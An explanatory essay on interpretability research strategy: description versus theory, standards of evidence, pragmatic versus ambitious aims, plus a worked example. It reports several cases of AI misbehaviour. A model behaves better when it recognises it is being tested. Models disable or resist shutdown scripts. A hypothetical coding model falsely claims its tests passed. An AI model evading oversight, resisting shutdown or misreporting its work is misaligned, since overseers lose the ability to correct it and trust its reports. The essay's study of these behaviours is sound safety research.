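Catalogue entries may need rewriting, and the theories behind them may be wrong, so a team that wants to understand a network has to decide how to spend its first year. Some researchers would have the team describe what it finds. Others would have it help build a mathematical theory of training, establish what a result can prove, or work on a problem whose solution would be useful now.

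### Describe first

Olah and Jermyn want researchers to treat qualitative results as "first class citizens". Someone who finds something striking inside a network should be able to publish a careful description of it, even if no single number summarizes it. A metric may track the wrong thing, and measuring it more carefully won't reveal that.

Scientists normally use statistics to avoid mistaking chance for a discovery, so researchers who do without them need another safeguard. Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it. Their main example is Robert Hooke, who drew the cells he saw under a microscope in 1665. Even if he had left out hundreds of uninteresting specimens, chance would not have produced the rows of small compartments he drew. They think the pattern of weights between the curve detectors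 in InceptionV1 is equally hard to dismiss. But a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a photograph that a network supposedly relied on, can look richly structured merely because the photograph is.

The history of cells is also a reason for caution, because a striking pattern shows that something is there without showing what it is. Hooke saw the empty walls of dead cork cells more than 170 years before Schwann and the botanist Matthias Schleiden proposed that all animals and plants consist of cells. Malpighi at first mistook the capillaries for nervous tissue, and Cammarata long missed the V in the images for the cat-and-car neuron. Olah and Jermyn partly agree. They write that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, and they find a result more convincing when it has other support. They make a good case for publishing descriptions, but a team still needs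 a way to test its interpretations of them.

### Build theory alongside description

Simon and colleagues call their programme learning mechanics, after the part of physics that works out how forces move objects. In their analogy, the moving object is the network's whole set of weights, and the gradients transmit the forces. They want a theory that starts from the training rule and makes testable quantitative predictions. Like the physics of gases, it would mostly describe totals and averages, such as the loss, rather than individual weights.

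A finding from 2021 is a good example. Take a single weight $w$ and a bowl-shaped loss $L = \tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the bowl curves. One step of gradient descent gives

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\lambda w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

If the step size $\eta$ is 0.1 and the curvature $\lambda$ is 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so it jumps from side to side but settles at the bottom. If $\lambda$ is 25, the factor is −1.5 and each jump is larger than the last. The limit is $\lambda = 2/\eta$, which is 20 here. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpest curvature of the loss while training real networks on the full dataset at every step. It rose to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed near that value. Theorists later worked out that training does not diverge because a real loss is not a perfect bowl, and the growing jumps push the weights towards flatter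 regions, where the jumps shrink again.

Cohen and colleagues found this pattern in three kinds of network, and describing it doesn't require knowing what any neuron responds to.

Another piece of theory already saves engineers money. Engineers must choose settings such as the step size before training, and the best choice normally changes with the width of the network. Greg Yang and colleagues used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to work out how to rescale the settings so that the best choice stays nearly the same across widths. Engineers can then tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one.

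Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will be the physics of deep learning and interpretability its biology. Interpretability researchers would supply phenomena to explain, as they did with induction heads. Theorists would explain how such mechanisms develop during training. They would also state precisely and, where necessary, challenge four assumptions that interpretability researchers often leave unstated.

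| Assumption | What it means | A practice that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity | Describing activity as a sum of arrows |
| Locality | A feature or circuit sits in particular parts of the network | Switching off one part to learn what it does |
| Sparsity | Each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs | Preferring short lists of active components |
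| Compositionality | Complex computations consist of simpler ones | Explaining the whole network from its parts |

The best reason to involve theorists now is that researchers cannot use a tool to check the assumptions built into it. A sparse autoencoder, for example, returns a fairly short list of directions for almost any network activity, even from a network with random weights. If someone could derive from the data and the training rule when features should be sparse, researchers would have an independent check on the directions the autoencoder finds.

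Luria's work on bacteria is the closest historical parallel, because his scattered counts looked like poor technique until he and Delbrück worked out how much scatter the mutation hypothesis predicts. The genetic code shows the risk of starting with theory, since theorists spent eight years trying to explain a table that may be largely an accident of evolution. Much of what people want to know about a particular model may also be accidental. Simon and colleagues concede that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, but reply that it and interpretability study the same networks at different levels. That is reasonable, but the levels are still far apart. The theory's clearest successes concern curvature, step sizes and loss, and nobody can yet reliably predict from the data and the network's design how fast a realistic model's loss will fall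 as the model grows. A team that needs to know what one model is doing shouldn't wait for the theorists, though it can use their help.

### Settle what a result can prove

Hu and colleagues think interpretability researchers are relearning a lesson that neuroscientists learned slowly. Around 1970, neuroscientists found brain cells that respond to faces, and some proposed that such cells explain how the brain represents objects. Later neuroscientists found that many cells carry the information jointly, and began to study how the joint pattern changes over time and which other cells use it. They made progress by splitting the question of how the brain recognises objects into narrower questions that each need their own evidence.

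Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to cars can test whether single neurons are the right level by leaving that neuron out and checking whether the others still carry the information. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, the other neurons did. Someone who starts from a large group of neurons can check whether a few of them are enough to carry the information.

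Three other principles concern gaps between an observation and the conclusion that people tend to draw from it.

| What a researcher has found | What this leaves open | An example |
|---|---|---|
| A layer contains some information | Whether the network uses it | Language models can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require |
| Disabling a part changes behaviour | What the part does | Briefly silencing one brain region stops a zebra finch singing, but after permanent damage the bird recovers |
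| Several parts have known roles | How the parts depend on each other | Both halves of a mouse's brain hold a plan for its next movement |

An experiment on mice shows how to close the last gap. While a mouse waits to move, neurons in both halves of its brain are active in a way that predicts the movement. Each half might hold the plan on its own or need the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the wait. So either half can keep the plan and restore it in the other.

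Once researchers have such an account, Hu and colleagues want them to check which parts stay the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. Researchers may then need to go back and choose a different unit, because two models can use the same algorithm with different components. At every point they should also ask how much the result depends on how they measured it. A single study may address only one of these gaps, and the principles have no fixed order.

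Harvey's work on the veins fits this pattern. Fabricius had found the valves but misunderstood their function, and Harvey devised a test that could distinguish between the two accounts.

Researchers may still end up with two explanations that both look sound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams who studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. They require any explanation to be falsifiable and to trace a causal chain step by step. To choose between explanations that meet these requirements, they give most weight to three virtues. A good explanation is simple, it predicts observations that were not available when it was proposed, and it is hard to vary, meaning that small changes would make it worse. "This neuron detects cats and cars" is easy to vary because anyone can add pool tables to the list, whereas "this neuron detects a V shape" cannot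 be adjusted to fit a strong response to a circle.

They also think that current methods neglect co-explanation, the extent to which an explanation accounts for several observations together better than it accounts for each one separately:

$$\text{co-explanation} = \log_2 \frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)}$$

Suppose explanation $E$ gives each of two observations a probability of 1/2 but implies that they occur together or not at all. If both occur, their joint probability is 1/2 and the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4, so $E$ scores $\log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1$ bit. A catalogue that treats the two as unrelated entries scores zero, however accurate the entries are.

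Simplicity, falsifiability and being hard to vary can also make a false theory look good. The genetic code that Crick, Griffith and Orgel proposed had all three virtues, but an experiment refuted it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can answer that their list also includes predicting new observations, and the code failed that test. But this means that the test mattered much more than elegance in judging the code.

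Rules of inference also do not determine which behaviour a team should study. They are most useful after the team has picked a question, so perfecting them before starting research makes little sense.

### Work on useful problems first

In late 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Nanda (2025) explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and the team gave its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI systems, finds a proxy task (a test on today's models that tracks progress on that problem), and tries the simplest methods first.

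Its main example comes from Anthropic. When researchers there ran their usual tests for misbehaviour on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on one pair of contrasting prompts to get a direction associated with being under test. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Lindsey's team only partly understood the model, and this direction worked better than anything they got from sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team acknowledges that subtracting the direction might have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, but doubts this.

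The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity from a given number of components. It now thinks it learned little that way, because nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be. The team learned more by testing them on tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. But sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows any facts about a person it is asked about. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team says, building a dataset for it works better.

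The simplest methods, reading a model's reasoning and changing its prompt, are sometimes enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, which looked like a wish to survive. DeepMind researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it could not both finish its assigned problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resist even with such an instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

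Daniel Tan had left mechanistic work about a year earlier for similar reasons. In *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, he writes that researchers cannot agree on what features are, and that models now come with tools and other software that analysing neurons leaves out. He compares his new approach with inoculation, which people practised long before Robert Koch developed the germ theory of disease. Semmelweis's handwashing, which also preceded the theory, is an equally good comparison.

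Both cases also show what people lose without a theory. A treatment found by trial can save lives at once, but it gives little help with the next disease. Edward Jenner introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1796, but the next vaccines came only around 1880, after Louis Pasteur had begun to grow and weaken the microbes responsible. Many doctors ignored Semmelweis, who could not explain convincingly why handwashing worked.

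A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team grants that undirected curiosity may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some researchers should follow it, but thinks too many already do.

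Darwin's example supports the critic more on how long to explore than on whether to test predictions. He spent eight years on barnacles, while the DeepMind team aims to drop a line of exploration after about two weeks without signs of progress. But the team's definition of a proxy task is broad enough to include any prediction that could fail, and Darwin tested such a prediction when he counted varieties in large and small genera.

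Some of the most useful work did not begin with a task. Lindsey uses tasks to validate an insight but finds them less helpful while he is looking for one. Researchers studying what makes a chatbot act like an assistant worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activity that they could test. The DeepMind team attributes such successes partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, which few researchers have.

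*The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out a problem with comparing every method to the simplest one. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, so if researchers keep only the methods that beat those that skip this step, they will drop work that produces understanding. This is a serious risk for young methods. In the early seventeenth century, the microscope would have done worse than the naked eye on many tasks. But there is less reason to be patient with a method that still does worse than simpler ones after years of development, as sparse autoencoders did when compared with a single pair of prompts.

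### Aim for full understanding anyway

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. A proper debugger lets a programmer see everything at once and discover wrong assumptions she didn't know she had made. He also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from present ones, and that people can tell when a safety method is about to fail only if they know why it works, not just that it has worked so far.

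Gao thinks researchers can also measure progress towards full understanding. In 2022, researchers traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison favours the newer work, because they trained new models with few connections instead of explaining an existing one.

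The speakers in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from 2023, disagreed about how complete an explanation must be. Researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of it and measure how much of the performance survives, on a scale from 0 (the part always gives its average output) to 100 per cent (the part works normally). For a whole model, basic things such as grammar account for most of the scale. One speaker estimated that replacing GPT-4 with an explanation that recovered less than 98 per cent would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that covers 90 per cent might therefore leave out everything that makes GPT-4 dangerous. Another speaker answered that GPT-4 may be much better in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere, so a partial explanation could be enough if it covers those places. That speaker also expected nobody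 to reach 99 per cent.

A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is impossible because no one can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Gao accepts that full understanding may not be possible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) is more confident, though the company has a commercial interest in the outcome. *On Optimism* compares interpretability tools to the microscope, which was valuable mainly for the biology people discovered with it.

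Biologists have completed both the table of the genetic code and the worm's wiring diagram. The table applies, with small exceptions, to every living thing, but the diagram is not enough to predict what a worm will do. Gao's bet looks much better if the parts that researchers understand in small models recur in large ones, as he expects some to.

### Ten thousand labels or one hypothesis

Suppose a company is about to release a coding model that sometimes reports that its tests passed when it never ran them. A small team can either label 10,000 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model or test the hypothesis that the model loses track of whether it has run the tests in long sessions. The numbers below are made up unless a source is given.

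The team should first check whether its features are stable. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30 per cent of features turned up again in a retrained dictionary. At that rate, about 7,000 of the team's 10,000 labels would describe features that a colleague with another dictionary could not find. The team could train a second dictionary and label only the features that appear in both. It could also label neurons, which are the same in every copy of the model, although researchers dispute how many of them have a single meaning. The hypothesis does not depend on features or neurons, because it is about what the model does in a long session.

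The hypothesis is worth testing only if it makes a prediction that could fail. If the model loses track of whether it has run the tests, the team should be able to nearly eliminate the false reports by inserting a line just before each report stating that the model has not run them. Suppose the model gives false reports in 40 of 200 sessions. If the team inserts the line into 200 similar sessions and still gets about 40 false reports, the hypothesis is wrong. If it gets none, the hypothesis has passed, but the line might also have worked by suggesting that somebody is checking. To test that explanation, the team needs another 200 sessions with a line that says a person will review the work and does not mention the tests.

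If only the first line helps, the model had probably lost track, and a reminder may fix the problem. If both help equally, the model may have had the information all along, which is more worrying and would give the team a reason to look inside. The team could compare the model's activity in sessions with and without test runs, find a direction that differs, and change it to see whether the report changes. This would show whether the model uses the information or merely contains it, a distinction Hu and colleagues insist on.

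A team without a hypothesis has more use for labels, since a label might suggest one. But suppose that the dictionary has 4 million features and 50 of them bear on the false reports. A random 10,000 would contain, on average,

$$50 \times \frac{10{,}000}{4{,}000{,}000} = 0.125$$

of the relevant features, so about seven times in eight the team would find none. It would do better to collect 100 sessions with false reports and 100 honest ones, pick out the few hundred features that differ most between them, and label only those.

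AI agents have made labelling much cheaper. Goodfire already used them for interpretability research in 2025. If an agent reads 5,000 words or word fragments per feature, and a million of them cost $5, then labelling 10,000 features costs

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 5{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$5 = \$250$$

A person who spends ten minutes checking each label would need about 1,670 hours, which is most of a working year. She could check a random 100 in two or three days. If 90 of those were right, she would know that roughly nine in ten of all the labels are right, but not which ones. Agents also make it easier to run the 600 sessions for the hypothesis, so easier labelling alone does not settle which should come first.

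The deadline matters more. If the company releases the model in two weeks, the team should test the hypothesis, because it can finish in time and the result bears directly on the release. If the team has a year, a catalogue could save more time than it takes to make, because it can help with many questions. Suppose a well-checked catalogue takes ten weeks to make and saves one week on each later question. If the team investigates one question every two weeks and the company replaces the model after sixteen weeks, the catalogue helps with eight questions and saves eight weeks, two fewer than it took to make. But if the new model is similar enough that the old labels still save half a week on each of the next eight questions, the total rises to twelve weeks, and the catalogue is worth making. Before making the full catalogue, the team can estimate how useful its labels will be for the next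 model by labelling a few hundred features in the current one and checking how many of those labels still hold in the next.
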